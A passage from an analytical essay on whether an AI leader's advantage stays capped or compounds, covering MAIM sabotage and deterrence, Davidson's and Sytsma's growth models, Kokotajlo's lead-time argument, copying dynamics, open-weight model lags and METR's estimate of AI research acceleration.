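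This objection is weaker if compute does cap the lead. A rival can then estimate the leader's pace from its chips and power supply, which are hard to hide. If better algorithms can make up for scarce chips, a rival learns much less from counting chips, but then compute does not cap the lead either. Detection is therefore hardest in an uncapped race, which is the race MAIM's defenders fear most.

#### Timing

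Rivals have to carry out sabotage before the leader is strong enough to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. They answer that in most projections this would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger for sabotage if those projections were wrong. Their answer applies well to a capped lead, because a shortage of compute slows the leader between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence.

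*Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not stop it permanently. Algorithms and chips keep improving even if nobody dares to build the largest data centres, so a smaller and less visible project could eventually pass the level that states had agreed to prevent.

#### Escalation

An attack on a data centre is an attack on another country's territory. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a state considering sabotage has to consider whether it would start a nuclear war. The leading state may decide that its rival is bluffing. If better security eventually makes covert interference impossible, missiles will be the only option left, and a rival that wrongly believes a secret project is close to success might use them.

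In the first detailed critique from RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that MAIM's threat may not deter. A state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed, and a state that goes ahead has a chance of success. This objection would be strong if MAIM required states to abandon AI, but a state that avoids only fully automated research keeps most of its AI industry, so it has much to lose by defying the threat.

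Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage is dangerous but say that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. In their view, agreed escalation steps, inspections and regular talks would make these pressures less dangerous. States may not be able to agree on such measures during a race, and the proposal is much less reassuring without them.

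### Sabotage against a slow lead

A capped lead gives the laggard more time to prepare sabotage, but also fewer occasions that would justify it. In the example where the leader works three times as fast and doubles its capability every two months, the capability ratio grows by about 26% a month, so no month looks very different from the one before. A laggard that keeps waiting for better evidence will be sixteen times behind after a year.

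In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks gradual progress makes violence unlikely. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields much earlier than in others, with years between a discovery and its practical use. There would be no single moment when one state could impose its will, and no obvious threshold at which the other should attack. He also doubts that either country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues warn that if both sides nevertheless adopted MAIM, they would watch each other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

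A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the size of the gap determines whether states would sabotage each other. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason for sabotage. But if progress accelerates, even a short time lead can become a large difference in capability, and then states would probably act. A capped lead fits the first case only as long as diffusion keeps the capability ratio small.

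Sabotage would also have to be extensive to cancel such a lead. In a year, the leader in the example doubles its capability six times and the laggard twice. To stop the gap from growing, the laggard would have to set the leader back four doublings, or eight months of work, every year. If progress depends only on compute, that would require disabling about two-thirds of the leader's chips. One successful attack would not be enough, because the leader would rebuild, though data centres and advanced chips take much longer to replace than software.

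Copying the leader's models helps a laggard more and takes less effort. A laggard that stole the leader's best model every six months, and could fully use it, would never fall more than a factor of four behind. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap. A laggard in a slow race therefore has good reason to prefer theft, covert disruption and pressure on chip suppliers to bombing. Each is easier to carry out without a clear trigger than a missile strike, and less likely to start a war.

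### Protection and reassurance

The leader and the laggard can both make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its data centres, stays close to the frontier, and prepares its society for AI-enabled attacks. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead. These measures suit a capped lead, because a laggard only a few times behind has a reasonable chance of building effective defences.

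Offsets do not remove the laggard's fear of what the leader will do later. Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival that has sole control of superintelligence, whatever it promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might earn some of that trust. The United States could "tie its hands", for instance by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. Or it could take steps that make it difficult or even impossible for it to threaten another country's survival.

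Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. First, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from domination, and the gains from complete domination could outweigh any ordinary loss of reputation. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Second, governments change. A rival that trusts today's president has to consider the next one, and may suspect that any government would become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

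A capped lead makes the first problem smaller. If the leader could win a war only with heavy losses, it would gain less by breaking its promise, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it. The paper adds that rivals may doubt that domination is possible, or may expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to hold only until they do. It may not have to convince them completely, as long as it lowers their fear enough that starting a war seems the worse risk. The United States has accepted such limits before. At several points in the Cold War, it gave up some of its ability to win a nuclear war by designing its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable.

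## The case that a lead decides only if it compounds

A laggard that copies quickly can keep the gap tolerable when a rival does research three times as fast. But if the rival's advantage keeps growing, copying at a steady rate leaves the laggard further behind each year.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes the economic version of this argument in a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else. He describes the essay as speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

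### Growth that speeds up with size

Most economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3% a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large a century later.

Davidson expects this to change after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both the thinking and the physical work that people do. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to cause a significant acceleration. His equation for a country that grows in this way is:

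Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k determines how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/6000. The larger initially grows at 1% a year and the smaller at 0.67%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
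|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 67% |
| 75 | 240 | 80 | 3 | 75% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 | 98% |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 100, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it down.

The smaller economy always stays exactly 50 years behind, but the ratio between the two economies grows, reaching 60 in year 50 and 600 in year 140. At today's growth rate of about 3%, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both eventually doubled their output every two years, that 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, so the leader's output would be 128 times its rival's.

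A cap would slow this process without stopping it. In Davidson's equation, the ratio of the two growth rates equals the ratio of the two outputs, so the leader grows three times as fast as the laggard in year 75 and 51 times as fast in year 99. If a bottleneck kept the leader from growing more than three times as fast, it would be 4.7 times as large as the laggard in year 90 instead of six times, and 6.5 times as large in year 99 instead of 51 times.

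It is uncertain whether growth will speed up at all. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the feedback from better technology and higher output outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere was enough to make output infinite within six years.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They think this figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

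### What a country would need to outgrow the rest

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it grew alone. But countries trade, so he thinks the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with each other and had the same AI, they would be the larger economy and outgrow the United States. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output or belong to a bloc that does.

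Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates what a similar rise would do for the United States. He multiplies the ratio of American to foreign output, now about one to three, by eight, which gives the United States about 70%. But Britain only went from about 1% to about 8%, which is weak evidence that a country could go from 25% to 70% while other large economies also had AI. A bloc could more plausibly hold a majority, since the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output.

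Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Chipmaking, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on steps carried out in many countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it could credibly threaten to stop trading and negotiate a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also reduce its dependence gradually. If its economy later doubled every year, it would recover the lost output in less than two years.

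Davidson isn't convinced by this objection, but his reply depends on the loss being about equal for everyone. A supplier with a near-monopoly could lose less. If ASML expected a second country to have equally good AI within six months, it could refuse the leader's terms and wait.

Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology others had developed. After AGI, American companies would have a strong incentive to sell their AI abroad, because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. A German manufacturer might use American AI to build new robots in its existing factories, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the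 United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson thinks a group that had taken power in a coup might do so, as might a bloc of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and already restricts their access to chips. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* describes a policy of establishing global dominance "through technology exports", which is nearly the opposite of what Davidson's argument requires. The two are compatible only if America sells to its friends and can stop the technology from reaching its rivals.

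If a bloc succeeded, some of its members could also use the same strategy against the rest. If 100 people had equal shares of output, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its country from breaking away.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a short-term loss, controlled its own companies and tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. Even then, growth would eventually reach the limits of technology and the rest of the world would catch up. He suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead, because only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

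A company would find it much harder to outgrow the world, although it could more easily refuse to sell technology that helped its rivals. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals would match its AI in nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in that time. Davidson estimated one doubling a year for the period soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the company's AI might by then be far better than the first AGI.

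### The RAND model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled competition between two blocs, a leader and a follower. He defines a decisive economic advantage by whether the gap between them is growing or shrinking, so a small lead can qualify if feedback keeps widening it, while a large lead that is shrinking does not.

The model follows gaps in the quality of AI technology (T), in how widely the economy uses AI (D) and in the hardware that runs it (H). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. In simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

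dT/dt = φ + aT + βD

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + bD − τ(D − H)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + cH

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months. The coefficients a, b and c determine how each gap affects its own growth. If a is −0.14, copying and catch-up research halve the technology gap about every five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the gap widens by itself.

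The remaining terms link the gaps to each other. Using AI widely teaches developers how to improve it (β), better AI spreads more widely (ρ), and a higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term applies only when hardware is short (D is larger than H), and it holds back the use of AI. H then also replaces D in the first equation, because developers learn only from AI that someone can run.

Y is the income gap, which depends on technology, use and investment in other capital. When Sytsma runs the model with capital that adjusts quickly, Y is T + D. When capital builds up slowly from savings, the gap takes longer to open.

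When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close after the head start ends only if a + b is below zero and ab is larger than βρ. Sytsma always makes b negative, so a positive a breaks the second condition and the blocs diverge. They can also diverge when a is negative. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink on its own, and β and ρ are both 0.3. Then ab is 0.04 and βρ is 0.09. The leader learns from using its AI and uses it more as the AI improves, and this loop, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel, widens the gaps faster than diffusion closes them.

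When hardware is short and a is negative, the blocs diverge if βμ is larger than a(c + μ). The leader then uses its income to buy hardware, learns more from using AI on that hardware, and earns more as its AI improves. The hardware shortage becomes a moat, in Sytsma's terms, because it protects the leader's advantage.

#### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and the speed at which capital adjusts. The table gives the share of runs in which the gaps eventually closed and the share in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

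| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly affected whether it grew at all. In the remaining runs, between 16% and 38% of the total, the gap widened without reaching a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader's income in those runs averaged only about 30% more than the follower's. These runs count as decisive under Sytsma's definition, but a follower might not notice the widening gap for decades.

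Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive a, meaning that a lead in AI technology reinforced itself. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop and two through the flywheel. In an online summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to that gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

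He then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and use its AI.

| Response | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, no self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
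| Full-stack denial | weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The results depend partly on how strong Sytsma assumes each policy is. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, so it can make *a* negative only where *a* was already below 0.06, and his range for *a* goes up to 0.50. The figures for runs without self-reinforcement also come from only 82 cases. Sytsma doesn't model how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions. Today the United States, which leads in AI, has the most power to deny and already restricts its rival's access to chips, but the follower is the one that needs denial.

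#### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws should be positive. With his ranges for the other parameters, any positive *a* makes the gaps diverge, whether or not hardware is short, so his choice of range for *a* ensured that well over half the runs would diverge.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *a*, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative *a*, and 82 of those (5%) did. The overall share of 39% to 62% reflects how Sytsma mixed the two groups. Someone who accepts the rest of the model should expect a figure near 78% if they are sure that the leader's AI will widen its own lead, and near 5% if they think it will not. Sytsma says the shares describe the direction and strength of competitive pressures, and he does not present them as forecasts.

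The model also leaves out alliances, military power and trade in AI services, and Sytsma says that such an economic advantage does not imply that the leader could compel other countries to obey. He assumes that AI can completely replace human workers. When he relaxes this assumption in an appendix, the income gap opens at a different speed, but divergence is still possible.

### Steady drift or feedback

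The upper limit of 0.50 for *a* comes from a calculation that fits a capped lead badly. Sytsma starts from an estimate that better software currently doubles AI developers' effective compute every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He supposes automating research makes the leader four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4, or 4.2 a year. He counts half of this, because only some software progress improves the technology that matters to the economy, and then keeps a quarter of that to allow for rivals copying the leader. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50.

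A leader that does research four times as fast gains the same amount every year, however far ahead it already is. In the model, this advantage belongs in φ, the constant term, but Sytsma puts it in a, which multiplies the existing gap. The two choices give the same growth only when T is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times better. When T is 4.6, a hundredfold gap, an a of 0.50 raises T by 2.3 a year. By Sytsma's own conversion, that would take a research speed-up of about 14. Putting the advantage in a therefore turns a fixed speed-up of four into one that grows with the lead, which a cap rules out.

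If the leader's advantage adds a constant amount to the gap each year, diffusion can keep the gap finite. Suppose the leader gains 0.5 a year and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each year. The gap stops growing at 0.5/δ, where the two effects cancel, so the faster rivals copy, the smaller the final gap.

| Time for diffusion to halve the gap | Leader's technology when the gap stops growing |
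|---|---|
| 5 years | 37 times better |
| 2 years | 4.2 times better |
| 1 year | 2.1 times better |
| 6 months | 1.4 times better |

These figures may be too low, because the drift of 0.5 a year already includes Sytsma's allowance for copying. Without that allowance, the drift would be about 2 a year, and with a one-year halving time the gap would stop growing at about 18 times.

A finite gap can also be very large if the other feedbacks add to it. Suppose the technology gap and the gap in use would each halve in about 2.3 years by themselves, hardware is plentiful, and β and ρ are both 0.2. Then a permanent drift of 0.5 makes the leader's income about 75 times the follower's after 20 years, and the ratio levels off near 150. So treating a capped lead as drift removes the endless widening, but the leader can still become much richer than the follower.

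Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches the same kind of balance in a model of an AI leader and follower. The gap grows at the leader's research speed and shrinks through the follower's research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If both research speeds are constant, the gap settles at their difference divided by that share.

Once the gap has settled, the follower advances as fast as the leader, because copying makes up for its slower research. If the leader's research is r times as fast as the follower's own, the time lead is (1 − 1/r)/δ, where δ is now the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's calibration that share is 10.6%. The lead would then settle at about 6.3 months if the leader's research were three times as fast, and at about 8.5 months if it were ten times as fast. Even with infinitely fast research, the lead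 would settle at 9.4 months, because the follower is always copying.

Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would take twelve months to catch up with a leader that stopped, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about how long real leads last. The balance also depends on constant speeds. If both developers accelerate while copying stays almost as slow as before, which is what Kokotajlo expects of leaks, even a capped lead grows in capability.

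Sytsma acknowledges part of this. He notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap in his model would become very large but finite instead of growing forever. He also includes a "stable gap" example, in which the leader stays ahead by a bounded amount for 20 years. In this example, each gap would shrink by about 15% a year on its own, and the feedbacks between the gaps are weak or moderate.

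In his example, though, nothing keeps pushing the leader forward after its six-month head start, so it is not a capped lead. Under his equations the gap closes by about 2% a year, so it would take more than 30 years to halve. It closes only because hardware is short. With plentiful hardware, the same parameters make βρ (0.08) larger than ab (0.0225), so the gap would widen.

### Whether the cap itself can rise

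A capped lead could also compound through hardware, without AI that improves itself. If chips limit research, the research effectiveness ratio follows the ratio of chips, and a leader that earns more can buy more chips. The threefold lead then becomes fourfold or fivefold, even though the leader's AI never overcomes the limit set by chips.

Sytsma's μ measures how strongly income feeds into hardware. His range corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of output a year on AI infrastructure. The low end is close to current world spending on cloud infrastructure, and the high end represents a wartime mobilisation. To see how much depends on learning from use, suppose a is −0.1, c is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, so that a(c + μ) is 0.015. If β is 0.2, βμ is 0.01, which is less than 0.015, and the follower catches up, but if β is 0.5, βμ is 0.025, which is more, and the leader pulls away. Sytsma says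 no historical evidence shows which value of β is closer to the truth.

The hardware loop is slow compared with the months usually discussed in arguments about AI races. The follower would usually have more than a decade before the gap reached a hundredfold. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, so the follower could build several generations of factories before then, unless the leader can stop it from buying the machines to equip them.

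## How faster research turns into better technology

Whether a capped lead stays small or compounds depends on how faster research translates into better technology. A developer that does three times as much research as its rivals can end up with technology much more or much less than three times as good, depending on how hard new ideas become to find and how quickly rivals copy them. The three illustrations below all give the leader a threefold advantage in research and change only those two conditions.

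### Illustration 1: no saturation and no copying

Suppose progress never gets harder and the laggard learns nothing from the leader. Call the progress the laggard makes in one year a laggard-year. In two years, a leader that works three times as fast makes six laggard-years of progress while the laggard makes two, so the lead is four laggard-years. In general, if the research effectiveness ratio is r, the lead after t years is (r − 1)t laggard-years.

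*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so the same performance takes a sixth of the compute. If two developers start equally efficient, and the leader improves at that rate while the laggard takes three years to make the progress the leader makes in one, then after two years the leader is 36 times as efficient as when it started and the laggard is 3.3 times as efficient. The leader is then about 11 times as efficient as the laggard, and after four years about 119 times.

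A lower cap only delays this. With a ratio of 1.5, the leader needs eight years instead of two to get four laggard-years ahead.

### Illustration 2: diminishing returns

In most fields, researchers make the easy discoveries first. Growth economists represent this with an equation for the level of technology, A:

dA/dt = θR^λ A^(1−β)

R is research input (labour and compute combined), and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much parallel work is duplicated, and λ = 1 means no duplication. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

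Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, θR^λ/A^β. If inputs grow steadily, technology eventually grows steadily too, which requires R^λ and A^β to grow at the same rate. If the leader always has k times the laggard's inputs, both developers' technology eventually grows at the same rate, so R^λ/A^β is the same for both and the capability ratio settles at k^(λ/β). The laggard reaches the leader's present level when its inputs reach the leader's present inputs, which takes log₂(k) doublings, or 1.58 for k = 3.

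| λ/β | Capability ratio when the leader has three times the inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 |

The exponent therefore matters as much as the cap, and it also bears on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If AI did all the research and better software worked like extra researchers, R would rise in proportion to A, and progress would speed up whenever λ was larger than β. So anyone who thinks that only a compute shortage prevents an intelligence explosion should also expect three times the inputs to produce a capability ratio above three.

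The technology gap takes time to settle. The next table assumes that λ and β both equal 1, that everyone's inputs double each year, and that the two developers have equal technology when the leader's inputs jump to three times the laggard's.

| Years since the jump | Ratio of inputs | Research effectiveness ratio | Capability ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 12 months |
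| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 16 months |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.75 | 18 months |
| Long run | 3 | 1 | 3 | 19 months |

The leader always has three times the laggard's inputs, but it soon makes only slightly more progress per month because it has already used up the easier ideas. Because a chip shortage caps inputs, it also caps the technology gap when returns diminish, though the gap may settle well above or below threefold.

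This equation treats technology as one quantity. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that each capability has its own stock of easy discoveries, so progress comes in a burst when someone first pursues it and then levels off. A leader could then have an overwhelming advantage in one capability and a small one everywhere else. That lead is temporary if the laggard later enters the field and makes the same discoveries, but it may last a year or two.

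### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument required the leader to start 0.3 to 3 years ahead and keep that lead through a few years of very fast progress. He thought the lead was more likely to grow than shrink, because the leader could hoard its discoveries, attract talent and investment, collect more data from users, and lobby for regulations that held competitors back.

In the 2021 review, he said that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time, and that none of his critics had caught the mistake. A project that hoards discoveries builds up a growing stock that nobody else has. But if everyone innovates ten times faster, the project needs a stock ten times as large to stay the same number of years ahead. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth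 century, at least when the leading project produces only a small share of all progress. The factors on his list would have to be "very strong indeed" to overcome this.

Illustration 2 gives the same result. The time lead is log₂(k) times the doubling time of inputs, so it shrinks as inputs grow faster.

| Time for inputs to double | Time lead with three times the inputs | Inputs needed to keep a 12-month lead |
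|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 38 months | 1.4 times the laggard's |
| 12 months | 19 months | 2 times |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 4 times |
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 4,096 times |

His analogy of two identical cars, which stay three seconds apart as they speed up, does not contradict the table. The cars keep that time gap only because the distance between them grows. Likewise, a research leader could keep a constant lead in time only if its advantage in inputs kept rising, and a cap rules that out.

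A shorter time lead can be just as strong when progress is faster. Kokotajlo still believes that the lead a project needs for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If so, the pace of progress doesn't affect whether the lead is enough, because the lead the project has shrinks at the same rate. The question is then whether a threefold advantage in research inputs, or 1.58 doublings, is worth as much as thirty years of industrial-era progress. If inputs doubled every 15 years in that era, thirty years was two doublings, and the leader would need four times the laggard's inputs. It would need 2.8 times if they doubled every 20 years, and eight times if they doubled every ten. A threefold advantage is thus close to the boundary under his own assumptions, whether AI makes progress ten times faster or a hundred.

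A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He thought a measure based on ideas would probably be better, and that it would be striking if historical data showed that the years needed for dominance had fallen as fast as the output of ideas had risen. Nobody in the discussion produced such data.

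Kokotajlo wrote that the error meant his argument supported "something close to the opposite conclusion", namely that dominance becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread among projects. He remained puzzled because history seemed to him to contain many sudden upsets in the balance of power. He still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, so he thought dominance was "probably" more likely in an AI boom than in earlier accelerations.

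### Illustration 3: copying

Return to a leader that works three times as fast, with no diminishing returns, but now let the laggard copy. Suppose that copying closes a share d of the lead each year. If L is the lead in laggard-years, then:

dL/dt = (r − 1) − dL

As in Gan's model, the lead stops changing when copying removes as much as the leader adds, which here happens at L = (r − 1)/d. Dividing L by r gives the lead in calendar time. With d = 2, copying at its current pace would close the lead in half a year if the leader stopped adding to it.

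| Share of the lead closed each year, d | Settled lead in laggard-years | Time lead | Ratio if the leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 months | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 months | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 months | 1.3 |

With d = 0.5, the lead settles at the same four laggard-years that the leader in Illustration 1 passes after two years.

Doubling the leader's speed advantage from three times to six would lengthen its time lead by only a quarter, but halving the speed of copying would double that lead.

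The size of the leader's advantage then depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a leader that is three months ahead is 1.6 times as efficient as its follower. Suppose progress becomes ten times as fast for both developers. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to about nine days and the leader is still 1.6 times as efficient. If copying doesn't speed up, the lead remains three months and the leader becomes 88 times as efficient.

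### How far apart developers are now

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies sell access to but don't release, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight release to the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. The lag is the number of days between the two releases.

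The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At their release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Kimi K3 95 days.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The difference suggests that developers of open models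 tune them to well-known tests, or that test questions get into the training data. Either would make public benchmarks understate the lag.

The yearly sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate converts these lags into ratios of efficiency.

| Comparison | Lag | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | 1.6 |
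| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1.8 |
| Amazon Ergo on 3 December | 177 days | 2.4 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 7 months | 2.8 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 3.3 to 4.5 |

These ratios describe how much less compute the leader needs for the same performance, and a model that is 1.6 times as efficient need not be 1.6 times as useful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a rough check with a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, and converts that gap into closed models completing tasks 1.74 times as long. At the sixfold rate, a 4.4-month lead would give an efficiency ratio of 1.9, so the two methods roughly agree.

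Mozilla also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Raschka's lags have fluctuated between about two and six months since 2024, which gives little support to a steady narrowing of the gap.

The gap may even be growing while the lag in days stays about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier at release, close to Llama 3.1's 71 days in 2024, but the frontier has probably moved faster since then. If it now moves 1.9 times as fast, 64 days contain as much progress as 122 days did in 2024, and the efficiency ratio has risen from about 1.4 to 1.8. This is the pattern in Illustration 3 when copying does not keep up with research.

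These figures don't measure a developer's lead over its nearest rival, which is often another closed developer with a shorter lag. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, which would make the true lag longer. For China, the true lag could be shorter, since Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models closed.

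### How fast the leaders are speeding up

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

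The 1.9-fold acceleration compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a rival. If a rival had kept to the old pace, Anthropic would gain 0.9 years of old-pace progress on it each year. But rivals use AI for research too, and the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Dividing 1.9 by 1.4 gives a research effectiveness ratio of about 1.4, far below three. This is a rough guess, because the pooled figure includes Anthropic's own models and METR thinks that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its abilities.

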